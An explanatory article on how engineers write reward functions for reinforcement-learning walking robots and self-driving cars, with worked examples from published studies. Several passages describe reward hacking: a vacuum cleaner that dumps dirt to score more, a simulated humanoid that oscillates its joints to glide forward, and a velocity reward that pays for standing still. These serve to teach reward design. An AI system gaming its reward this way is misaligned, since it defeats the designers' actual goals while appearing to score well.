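# Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning: Hand-Written Reward Functions for Walking Robots and Self-Driving Cars

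## What is a reward function, and why must someone write it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what just happened, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that score higher. The formula that computes these scores is called the reward function. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train walking robots and self-driving cars, and in both cases a person has to write the reward function because neither walking nor driving has a built-in score.

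### The learning loop

Suppose a two-legged robot has a motor at each joint and a command to walk forward at one metre per second. Fifty times a second, a neural network reads the robot's sensors and outputs a target position for every joint. The motors move the body, and the reward function produces one number for that fiftieth of a second. This rate is ordinary. The controller in *TACT-ful* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk with a payload, runs at 50 hertz, and *ReLoco* (2026), which covers walking and getting up after a fall, uses the same step of 0.02 seconds.

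The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that determines what can happen next, such as the position and speed of every limb and the slope and slipperiness of the floor. The *observation* is the part of the state that the network receives. The whole state is available in a simulator but not on a real robot. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), for example, the full state is available during training, but the finished robot has only its onboard sensors. The network outputs an *action*, and the trained network is the *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions.

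An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and *termination* is whatever ends it. In *TAGA* (2026), a study of agile humanoid walking over varied terrain, an episode lasts at most 20 seconds and stops early if the robot leaves the terrain or its torso tips too far from upright. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) ends an episode as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. At fifty steps a second, a robot receives 1,000 rewards in a full 20-second episode but only 25 if it falls after half a second.

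Nobody shows the network a correct step, so the learning algorithm has to work from the rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm used in most work on walking robots. PPO runs the current policy for a while, records the rewards, and estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than the policy would usually collect from the same situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A clipping rule removes any further gain from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 percent in one round.

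Schulman and colleagues compared results with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to a collapse on one of the seven tasks.

PPO is still the standard choice for policies that will run on real machines, though faster algorithms now exist. Seo and colleagues used two of them to train humanoid walking in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, much faster than PPO. They used the same short list of reward terms for all three algorithms. The algorithm can thus be replaced without rewriting the reward function, and a better one only learns faster to do whatever that function rewards.

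### Adding up the rewards

What training maximises is the total over an episode. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this total, the *return*, as

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t of the episode,

where τ is the episode's whole sequence of states and actions, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The shorthand for one step's reward is R(s, a, s′). The next state s′ belongs in the formula because some outcomes show up only as a change: the distance a car covers in one step is the difference between two positions. The same policy will meet different floors and different shoves, so its score is the average return over many episodes.

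Most algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay. Schulman and colleagues and *TACT-ful* both set γ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for 61 percent of its full value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. Seo and colleagues got better results on simple walking with 0.97, which at that rate leaves a reward one second away with 22 percent of its value. Knox and colleagues point out that for tasks with a natural end, the undiscounted sum is generally the correct statement of the problem, and that researchers discount because it helps deep learning algorithms find a solution. Discounting can change which policy scores best, because trouble far in the future barely lowers the discounted sum.

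Discounting also limits how much future reward a robot can lose by falling and ending its episode early. If each step gives at most 1 point and γ is 0.99, that limit is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Some designers add an explicit penalty for falling. The reward in *T-GMP* (2026), another humanoid study, has a termination term with a weight of −200.

That word *weight* brings in the usual form of a hand-written reward, a weighted sum:

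R(s, a, s′) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *term* f measures one thing about the step, and each weight w sets how much that thing counts. For example, the first term in *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) is exp(−‖v − v_cmd‖²/σ), where v is the robot's horizontal velocity and v_cmd is the velocity the operator commanded. The term equals 1 when the velocities match and falls toward 0 as they differ more, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Its weight is 1.2. A second term of the same form, with weight 1.1, compares the robot's turning rate with the commanded one. Other terms reduce the reward for motor torque and for rocking of the body.

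Suppose the toy robot is commanded to walk straight ahead at one metre per second, and σ is 0.25 in both terms. If it follows the command exactly, it gets 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 points per step before penalties. At half the commanded speed, the velocity term drops to 0.37 of its maximum, and the total to about 1.54. If the robot stands still, it gets almost nothing for speed but the full 1.1 for matching the commanded turning rate of zero, which is nearly half the maximum total. It also loses little to the penalties because it uses little torque and hardly rocks. This reward for standing still is hard to see in the formulas without working through the numbers.

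### Why games have a score and roads do not

Schulman and colleagues also ran PPO on 49 Atari games, where they could use the score on the screen as the reward. The designers of a game like Pong had already decided what counts as doing well and assigned points for it.

A robot crossing a room has no built-in score to use as a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that the mathematics of reinforcement learning does not provide one either, because it defines the best behaviour for a given reward function without specifying where that function comes from.

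A reward function for driving has to combine many goals into a single number. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, lists the goals for an automated taxi, which was still hypothetical at the time. The taxi should reach the right destination, save fuel and time, obey traffic law, avoid disturbing other drivers, keep its passengers safe and comfortable, and make money. Some of these goals conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance how to weigh them against each other. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 points for a collision. The designer has then decided, perhaps without noticing, that a collision is acceptable if it gains the car more than 100 kilometres of progress.

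Knox and colleagues identify further difficulties that careful algebra cannot remove. The right weights depend on whose interests count, and passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents will not agree. The weights may also vary by region, as driving culture does. There is no established method for showing that one reward function serves all these people better than another. As far as Knox and colleagues could tell, designers train a policy and judge by eye whether they like the result.

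A reward function is the designer's statement of the task, and it can leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with those preferences and tests it on terrain made of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it drives straight in. Her tests could not have revealed the omission, because none of them included lava, and a reward function with an enormous lava penalty would have produced identical behaviour in all of them.

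"Inverse Reward Design" concludes that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously where that evidence runs out. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, robots built this way avoided lava that a literal reading of the reward led them into. The problem carries over easily to real robots and cars, since a literal reward gives zero weight to anything the designer forgot to mention. The solution is harder to carry over because motorways are far more complex than grid worlds, and nearly all the robots and cars in the literature still train on the literal formula.

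### Outcomes and hints

*Task reward* measures the outcome the designer wants. *Shaping reward* is extra reward for behavior that helps reach that outcome, added to speed up learning. The walking robot gets task reward for matching the commanded speed and shaping reward for lifting each foot to a certain height. A car gets task reward for arriving without a collision and shaping reward for staying near the middle of the lane.

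Designers are tempted to add hints to the reward because outcomes often come late. Much of what makes a drive good or bad is only known when it ends, and an untrained network will not get to the end. If the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, every early attempt scores 0, and PPO has no basis for favoring the more promising attempts.

The textbooks nevertheless advise against putting hints in the reward. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up during an eight-hour shift. It earns the most by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out. A point for every clean square at every moment would be a better measure, because the owner wants a clean floor. The chapter's general rule is to reward what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the machine should behave. Knox and colleagues note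 that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning gives nearly the same advice. Sutton and Barto would put a designer's knowledge of good technique in the policy's starting point or in the algorithm's initial estimate of how valuable each situation is.

The vacuum cleaner is an example of *reward hacking*, or earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

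Any term in a reward function can crowd out the others, whether it rewards an outcome or a hint. A car rewarded for saving fuel may brake and accelerate less readily, which could cause a collision. But Knox and colleagues point out that if the designer cares about both fuel and collisions, and the weights are right, a policy that gives up some of one for more of the other has made a trade the designer would endorse, and overall performance improves. With a hint there is no such assurance, because the policy can accumulate points for lane-keeping while everything the designer cares about gets worse. This is hard to notice because the hint may also make learning faster, so the designer sees quick early progress but not that the best performance the policy can reach has fallen.

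There is a reasonable argument for including hints in the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others showing that when the learner is limited, the best reward to give it may differ from the designer's real goal. Every real learner is limited, at least in training time. There is also a mathematically defined family of hints that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the advice against hints need not be a ban.

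Reward functions for walking robots follow the advice only loosely. Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, many of them prescribing how the robot should move, which makes tuning difficult and the results brittle. Their own reward has fewer than ten terms, and they add one only when training needs it. Even so, it includes a term for foot height and penalties for straying from a default pose and for feet that cross or point in different directions, all of which are hints by the textbook standard.

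It can also be hard to tell an outcome from a hint. A penalty on motor torque is an outcome if the owner cares about battery life, and a hint if the designer added it because low-torque gaits tend to look natural. Researchers' labels don't settle the question, since *T-GMP* keeps its task reward separate from the terms that enforce smooth motion, while *ReLoco* counts torque penalties as part of the task reward. When Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, they were confident that 13 contained shaping and thought another 2 were arguable. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none stated which parts of its reward were the goal and which were shaping.

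### Why the training happens in simulation

A policy needs a lot of practice, and a walking robot spends most of its early practice falling over. The main training stage in *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* took roughly 400 million steps. At fifty steps a second, one physical robot would need about three months of continuous movement, and someone would have to pick it up whenever it fell. In simulation, the stage took 31.5 hours. Seo and colleagues run thousands of simulated robots in parallel. The case for simulation is even stronger for cars, because mistakes made early in training could kill people on a public road.

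Simulation also makes rewards easier to write. Because the reward function is used only during training, its terms can include quantities that the simulator computes exactly but the real machine measures badly or not at all, such as the body's true speed over the ground.

The drawback of training in simulation is that the simulator never quite matches the real robot. Seo and colleagues describe the usual routine, which is to train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, find that the motors or sensors behave differently from the model, correct the model and train again. To make the policy less dependent on any one version of the physics, they randomly vary friction, mass and motor response during training and push the robot every few seconds.

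Designers can also rewrite the reward on each pass through that routine. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, keeps observations, actions, reward terms and terminations in separate modules, so a designer can add or delete a reward term without touching unrelated code. The framework can also log how much each term contributed. When a training run takes fifteen minutes, the designer can change a weight, retrain and watch the new gait several times in a morning.

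## What should the robot or car be able to observe?

A policy can respond only to differences that show up in its observations, so the choice of observations limits what it can learn from any reward. If a wet floor and a dry floor produce the same sensor readings, the policy must treat them alike, no matter how heavily the reward function penalises slipping.

### What a walking robot receives

Most walking robots receive nearly the same short list of inputs. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, on 48 numbers:

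- The direction of gravity in the body's own frame (3 numbers) shows how far the body leans. It leaves out the compass heading, which makes no difference to balance.
- The turning rates (3), from a gyroscope, separate a robot that is leaning steadily from one that is halfway through a fall. The rate about the vertical axis also lets the policy follow a command to turn.
- The joint angles (12), relative to a normal standing pose, fix where the feet are under the body.
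- The joint speeds (12) show whether each leg is swinging, braking or holding still.
- The last action (12) is the set of joint angles the policy most recently asked for. The gap between the requested and actual angle indicates how hard a joint is pushing. The reward also penalises abrupt changes of action, and the policy cannot keep a change small without the previous value.
- The commanded velocity (3) gives the forward, sideways and turning speeds that the operator wants. Without it the policy could only guess what the velocity-tracking reward asks for.
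- The body's actual velocity (3) lets the policy compare its speed with the command. The robot has no sensor that measures this directly.

*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a library of simulated robots and training code, uses the same list for all its walking robots. Its humanoids also receive a *gait phase*, a clock for each foot that repeats every stride and helps the policy time its steps. On rough ground, the policy also needs information about the terrain, so *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adds a scan of 187 ground heights to the same 48 numbers.

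### Which signals a robot needs

Designers mostly arrived at this list by experience. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, tried to measure which signals matter. They gave a simulated four-legged robot nine kinds of signal, 64 numbers in all: body position, gravity direction, turning rates, body velocity, joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, foot positions and foot contact. They trained policies to get up after a fall, trot and bound, then calculated how strongly each input influenced the actions at every time step. Their method, integrated gradients, gradually moves the inputs from zero to their actual values and calculates how much of the change in the output each input accounts for.

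Joint angles, gravity direction, body velocity and turning rates accounted for about 80 percent of the total influence. Their relative influence changed during a movement. In the getting-up task, gravity direction mattered most while the robot was flipping over, and joint angles mattered most once it stood.

Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on the important signals alone. Getting up used only gravity direction and joint angles, trotting added body velocity, and bounding used all four important signals. These policies achieved 94.7, 99.1 and 93.7 percent, respectively, of the scores of policies with all nine signals. With only the five less important signals, trotting reached 11.7 percent of the full policy's forward velocity, and bounding reached 5.9 percent.

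The comparison is flawed because the reduced policies also began their training episodes from carefully chosen poses, while the full policies began from random ones. The chosen poses may have made up for some of the missing signals. The result is still good evidence that a robot can trot without foot sensors, at least in simulation and on simple ground.

The nine candidates did not include the last action, but Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) tested it in *Acrobotics*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross an obstacle course, then repeated the training with one input at a time replaced by zeros. The policy trained with all inputs had an expected range of 87 to 100 percent of courses completed, based on four training runs.

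| Input removed | Courses completed |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0% |
| Body velocity | 10% |
| Last action | 19% |
| Roll and pitch (body tilt) | 75% |
| Joint speeds | 77% |
| Turning rates | 82% |
| Foot contact | 86% |
| Ten earlier observations | 88% |

Joint angles and body velocity ranked near the top in both studies. The results differ for tilt and turning rates, which had a large influence in the first study but whose removal did fairly little harm in the second. One likely reason is that a policy can rely on a signal when it is available but learn to do without it when it is not, for instance by estimating a turning rate from successive tilts. Retraining without the signal is the more direct test for a designer deciding which sensors to buy. However, with only four complete runs to compare, gaps of a few points in the table mean little.

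### What a car receives

A car's body is easier to describe than a robot's, but its surroundings are much harder to describe. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles in a scene. They used a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes, and hope eventually to run a policy on a real car there.

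Ten times a second, each copy receives its own speed and dimensions, which affect how soon it must brake and which gaps it fits through. It also receives the next two waypoints, so it can choose which way to go at a junction, and its distance and angle from the lane's centreline, so it can steer. It receives the position, heading, size and speed of the nearest 63 objects within 100 metres, from which it can judge whether their paths will cross its own. It also receives the nearest 200 road elements within 100 metres, which are short straight pieces of lane centreline, road edge or stop line, along with the colour of any traffic light. The policy's inputs also include the weights of its own reward.

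Sisask and colleagues gave the policy no object labels in training because the perception software on the real car does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. The policy has to infer the difference from size and speed.

The main alternative is a bird's-eye image of the scene. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on such images in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each image has separate layers for features such as the road, lane markings, planned route, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. A still image does not show movement, so earlier systems added layers for past moments. CaRL instead fills each vehicle's box with a value that represents its speed, which takes less memory.

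An image stays the same size however many cars it contains, and an ordinary image-processing network can handle it, but covering a long range is difficult. Jaeger and colleagues needed a wider view to score above 50 out of 100 on their benchmark, but with little training data the wider view made results worse because objects looked smaller and the number of pixels grew. A list can cover a long range with exact positions and few numbers, but the number of entries is capped, so the Tartu policy cannot observe the 64th-nearest object. The network must also give the same output regardless of the order in which objects are listed. One of the two Tartu networks does this by encoding each object separately and keeping the largest value of each feature across all objects.

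It is hard to say whether images or lists of objects work better. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) found that policies with a bird's-eye view did considerably better in unfamiliar test scenarios than policies with the other observation types tested. More recently, Jaeger and colleagues reported a score of 93.1 for their image-based policy on a benchmark built from real traffic, against 93.8 for Gigaflow, a 2025 self-play system that encodes lists of objects. Because the two systems differ in many other ways, these close scores show only that either kind of observation can support good driving.

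An observation can also keep a policy from learning behavior that the reward allows. Jaeger and colleagues' reward let the car leave the lane chosen by the route planner, but the policy followed the route drawn in its observation and apparently ignored the lane markings. It changed lanes at the planner's fixed locations, which led to crashes on highways. When they drew the route only inside junctions, the policy learned to choose its own lanes and had fewer of these crashes, but it started to take a wrong turn sometimes.

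### Rewarding what the policy cannot measure

Reward functions freely use *privileged information*, which is available in the simulator but not on the real machine. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalise foot sliding and, to protect the hardware, the force on each foot. They also reward time spent with a foot in the air. The policy's 48 inputs include none of these quantities.

This often works, because a policy can learn to increase its reward without being able to calculate it. If placing the feet gently lowers the average force penalty, training makes gentle steps more likely. It works less well when the best action depends on the hidden fact. A policy that cannot distinguish ice from concrete will learn whichever gait gives the best average return over the mix of surfaces it trained on. That may be a cautious gait everywhere or a quick one that falls on ice, depending on how common ice was in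 training and how large the penalty for falling was.

The simplest remedy is to give the policy a history of observations and actions. The policy can then detect, for example, that a leg is responding to the same command more slowly than usual, which may mean the robot is carrying a load. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers almost always include a short history, because sensors and motors respond with a delay and a single reading leaves out too much.

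Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, worked out how much history to give the policy for Cassie, a 31 kg two-legged robot. Describing Cassie's motion fully takes 40 numbers, of which its sensors reliably supply 26. The policy receives the last four time steps (about a tenth of a second) directly, along with a two-second record that a small network compresses. The long record helps it adapt to the robot's mass and motors, while the short one preserves recent detail that it needs for balance. This combination consistently outperformed the alternatives in simulation and on the robot, which completed a 400-metre run in 2 minutes 34 seconds. The gain from adding history depends on what information the current observation lacks. On the obstacle course in *Acrobotics*, where the policy already had the body's velocity,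 adding ten earlier observations made no clear difference.

A *state estimator* calculates the missing quantity and passes it to the policy as an input. To estimate a robot's velocity, it can add up accelerometer readings, but small errors accumulate. It can also assume that a foot on the ground is stationary and calculate the body's speed from that leg's joints, but this fails when the foot slips. A Kalman filter combines such sources, giving less weight to those with more expected error, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use one to supply the Go1's velocity. Some robots lack sensors good enough for this. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) leaves velocity out because the estimate tends to drift, and gives the policy its last three actions instead.

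Another remedy changes only the training. PPO compares the return that follows each action with a prediction from a second network, the *critic*, which learns alongside the policy. Suppose two simulated robots have identical sensor readings, but one has just been shoved. A critic with the same inputs as the policy predicts the same return for both, so if the shoved robot falls, training penalizes its last few actions for the fall. If the critic also receives the force of the shove, it predicts a lower return before the robot falls, which makes the assessment of those actions fairer.

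The robot does not use the critic after training, so the critic can receive any information the simulator has. In *PhoneBot* (2026), a study of a cheap humanoid with an onboard smartphone, the policy receives 52 numbers and the critic receives 120, including foot contacts and the time each foot has spent in the air. *Around the World* (2026), on a 270-gram four-legged robot, gives the critic 22 extra numbers, including pushes, true body velocity and changes in mass. *PGTT* (2025) adds only the true velocity, because the main reward term depends on it.

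Extra inputs do not always help the critic. When Jaeger and colleagues added extra critic inputs to their driving system, the driving score went from 42 to 41 and route completion from 93 to 94 percent. Both changes were well within the variation between training runs. A better critic also gives the finished policy no new information, so it cannot make up for a robot's inability to detect ice.

In *teacher-student training*, the designer first trains a teacher policy in simulation with privileged information, meaning accurate data that the real robot will lack, such as an exact map of the terrain. A student policy then practises with realistic sensors and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. This is much easier than learning from a reward because the teacher provides the correct action at every step.

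The student can copy only decisions that it can infer from its own observations. If the teacher steps left because of a hole that the student's sensors miss, nothing in the student's observations explains the step. A larger gap between teacher and student can harm the student, so *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) withholds contact information from its teacher, which performs well without it. *PGTT* uses no teacher, so that imitation does not constrain the behaviour, and Li and colleagues found that training Cassie's policy directly, with its history as input, worked better than having it copy a teacher.

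Designers can combine these methods. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a robot has to keep walking when a motor loses power. The critic receives information about the fault directly, while the policy learns to reconstruct a compressed summary of it from recent sensor readings, which the real robot also has.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The reward R(s, a, s′) covers a single time step, so it cannot express "come to a full stop first" unless the state contains a record of the past. A car crossing a stop line at 10 km/h has the same position and speed whether it stopped two seconds ago or never stopped. The designer has to add to the state a marker that switches on when the car stops near the line and resets after it crosses. The reward can then penalise crossing with the marker off.

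The policy also needs either the marker that records whether the car has stopped or a memory of its own. A car moving at walking pace one metre before the stop line should brake if it has not yet stopped and accelerate if it has. Without a record of the stop, the policy receives the same observation in both cases, even though they require opposite actions.

Walking rewards already rely on this kind of record. *MuJoCo Playground* rewards a foot for staying in the air, so it has to store when the foot last left the ground and when it last landed. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains four-legged robots to make and break contacts on command, gives its critic the time elapsed in the current contact stage. The salamander robot's reward for lifting its feet depends on the gait phase, so the policy receives the phase as an input. In Yu and colleagues' study, the phase accounted for 28 percent of the influence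 on trotting and 38 percent on bounding, more than any sensor signal. Without it, the robot did not learn a cyclic gait.

A further limit is that the Tartu map stores yield signs and stop signs as one kind of line. Yield signs are far more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treat every such line as a yield line and do not penalise crossing it. They could not have rewarded full stops at stop signs without also demanding them at yield signs. This limitation comes from the map, not from self-play. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives stop signs their own category, as CaRL does with a separate image layer.

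The better of the two Tartu networks at completing routes is a Transformer that receives information only about the current moment, so it would have needed a marker showing that the car had stopped, as well as separate categories. Yielding is harder to reward, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded.

The policy still received the stop lines, but apparently made little use of them. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. When they repeated the test with the lines hidden from the policy, yielding changed in only one encounter. The policies also often broke the stop-sign rule in CARLA.

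### Why the Tartu study hid some of the physics

Early Tartu policies took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit the tyres' grip. Sisask and colleagues added a limit of μg on acceleration, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. A car that takes a curve of radius r faster than √(μgr) runs wide. On a 20-metre curve, that limit is about 42 km/h for the car with the least grip and 57 km/h for the one with the most. The policy does not receive μ, so it cannot plan each curve around the exact limit.

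They also multiplied every steering and acceleration action by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. If a simulated car always turned exactly as commanded, a policy could learn one fixed steering angle for each bend. With an unknown factor, it has to detect when the car drifts from its intended path and correct the steering. Gigaflow varied its cars' steering and acceleration similarly but included the values in the observation.

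This variation was essential when the policies moved to CARLA, where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way. Policies trained without the hidden steering and acceleration factors steered too much or too little there and made no real progress. Sisask and colleagues give no scores for these policies, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The rest of the Tartu observation is still exact. In the simulator, no wall hides a cyclist and the perception system makes no errors in position. Sisask and colleagues say their policies must train with hidden objects and detection errors before they can work on a real car. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, by contrast, add random noise to every sensor reading when they train the Go1.

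## How is a reward for walking written, term by term?

The simplest walking rewards are those for Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, three simulated figures that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare learning algorithms in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and Walker2D has two legs. Both can move only within a vertical plane. Humanoid also has arms, moves in three dimensions and has 17 motors.

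### Speed, survival and effort

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the official documentation, gives the reward for one step as

R = 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖²

Here v is the forward speed of the torso in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, which each lie between −1 and 1. The constant 1 is the *alive bonus*, which Hopper earns on every step that it stays upright. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page has the same formula and constants, but the body is allowed to lean much further. Its *Humanoid* page has larger constants and adds a small, capped penalty for contact forces.

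| Figure | Alive bonus | Weight on speed | Weight on squared commands | Episode ends early if the torso is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | −0.001 | below 0.7 m, or over 0.2 radians (11°) from upright |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | −0.001 | outside 0.8–2.0 m, or over 1 radian (57°) from upright |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | −0.1 | outside 1.0–2.0 m |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds for Hopper. A Hopper that stood motionless throughout would score 1,000. The documentation sets a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 m/s. Survival counts for much more in Humanoid, where standing earns 5 points a step and walking at 1 m/s raises that to 6.25.

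The penalty for effort is very small. With all three motors at full power, Hopper loses 0.003 points a step, which it can offset by moving 3 millimetres per second faster. Humanoid's commands only go up to 0.4, and full effort from all 17 motors loses it 0.27 points a step, as much as walking 0.22 m/s slower. The penalty also doesn't depend on how abruptly the commands change, so a motor that flips between full forward and full reverse is penalised exactly as much as one that pushes steadily at full power.

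This helps explain why, as Ha and colleagues describe in their survey, policies that learn to move the MuJoCo humanoid forward often make its joints oscillate at high frequency, so that the body glides along. Such a policy would not work on a real robot.

Even these short formulas have had errors. In version 4 of Humanoid, a bug kept the contact cost at zero. Until version 5, all three figures also earned the alive bonus on steps when they no longer counted as upright. Scores from different versions are therefore based on slightly different rewards.

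### Following a commanded speed

The benchmark figures should go as fast as they can. A robot with an operator has to go at the speed the operator chooses, so current rewards use *velocity tracking*. *Bridging the Gap* lists the complete formulas and weights for seven robots. The study was about a learning algorithm called soft actor-critic, or SAC, and deliberately kept the rewards that earlier designers had written for PPO. Its lists are therefore a fair sample of common practice. The velocity term has the exponential form described earlier, known as an *exponential kernel*:

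w · exp(−‖c − v‖² / σ²), with σ = 0.5

Here c is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity, and σ is the width of the kernel. For the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, the weight w is 1.5, and the corresponding term for the turning rate has weight 0.75.

Suppose the operator commands 1.0 m/s straight ahead. The velocity term then gives the A1 these rewards:

| Actual speed (m/s) | Velocity reward |
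|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.28 |

Going too fast lowers the reward as much as going too slowly, and no speed earns more than 1.5. According to Ha and colleagues, designers commonly bound their reward terms with a kernel or by clipping because this makes training more stable.

Choosing σ involves a trade-off. A robot gains 0.24 points by speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s but only 0.03 by speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s, so its first attempts to move earn almost nothing. A wider kernel would reward those attempts more, but it would also give more to a robot that always stays below the target speed.

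The effect of a fixed width also depends on the commanded speed. If the operator commands 0.2 m/s, an A1 that stands still gets 1.28 points from the velocity term, because it is only 0.2 m/s too slow.

Designers who copy a kernel from a published table need to check the notation. *Bridging the Gap* gives σ as 0.5 and squares it, so the denominator is 0.25. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives σ as 0.25 and also prints it squared, so the denominator is 0.0625. Read literally, the *FT-WBC* formula means that a robot moving 0.2 m/s too slowly gets 53 percent of the maximum, compared with 85 percent under the A1's kernel.

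### What the other terms are for

A robot can move at exactly the right speed while it shakes, stamps or drags its feet. Most of the remaining terms are there to prevent this. Zhong and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back to keep working after a leg motor fails, and they state the purpose of each of their 17 locomotion terms. Their list, the survey by Ha and colleagues and the formulas in *Bridging the Gap* together cover the usual terms:

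- Vertical speed, squared, to stop the body from bobbing up and down.
- Roll and pitch rates, squared, to stop it from rocking. A robot can lean steadily without any rocking, so some rewards also penalise the tilt itself.
- Joint torques, squared and summed, to avoid large forces. Sustained load on a joint can overheat its motor.
- Joint accelerations, squared and summed, to avoid jittery movement.
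- Change of action, the squared difference between one set of joint targets and the next, to make the commands smooth as well as the movement.
- Time in the air for each foot, as a reward, to prevent dragging. Velocity tracking alone gives the robot no reason to lift its feet if it can shuffle at the right speed.
- Foot slip, the horizontal speed of any foot that is touching the ground.
- Foot impact, the force on each foot, to prevent stamping.
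- Collisions, a count of the body parts other than the feet that touch something.
- Termination, a single large penalty when the robot falls.

Some rewards add a second smoothness term, the square of aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, where aₜ is the current action. If a joint target rises by 0.1 every step, the change-of-action term is 0.01 and the second term is 0. If the target instead alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.16. The second term therefore penalizes trembling but not a fast, steady swing of the leg.

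There is little evidence of what each reward term does on its own. Ha and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues describe what designers intend each term to prevent, but they don't show what happens without it. Zhong and colleagues ran tests that removed modules of the controller, not reward terms. The gliding humanoid is the clearest example of a robot trained without smoothness terms, but its reward also differs from a modern one in several other ways. Ha and colleagues add that there are no general rules for choosing the terms and that balancing them is laborious. Some designers have tried to make this easier with potential-based terms, which are hints with a mathematical guarantee.

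### One step of the Unitree A1

The A1's full reward in *Bridging the Gap* has eight terms. The table below shows the calculation for one step for a robot that walks straight at 0.8 m/s when the command is 1.0 m/s. The weights are the published ones, but the other details of the movement are invented for the example.

| Term | Weight | Movement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.5 | 0.8 m/s | +1.28 |
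| Turning-rate tracking | 0.75 | no turn, none commanded | +0.75 |
| Vertical speed² | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.02 |
| Roll and pitch rates² | −0.05 | 0.5 rad/s | −0.01 |
| Torques² | −0.0002 | 5 N·m at each of 12 joints | −0.06 |
| Joint accelerations² | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² at each joint | −0.03 |
| Change of action² | −0.01 | 0.3 at each joint | −0.01 |
| Air time | 0.01 | 0.3 s | +0.003 |
| Total | | | about 1.90 |

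The size of a term's weight is a poor measure of how much the term matters, because the terms are in different units. In this example, the joint acceleration term removes more points than the change-of-action term, even though its weight is 40,000 times smaller. The air-time term has a weight that looks comparable to the others but contributes almost nothing.

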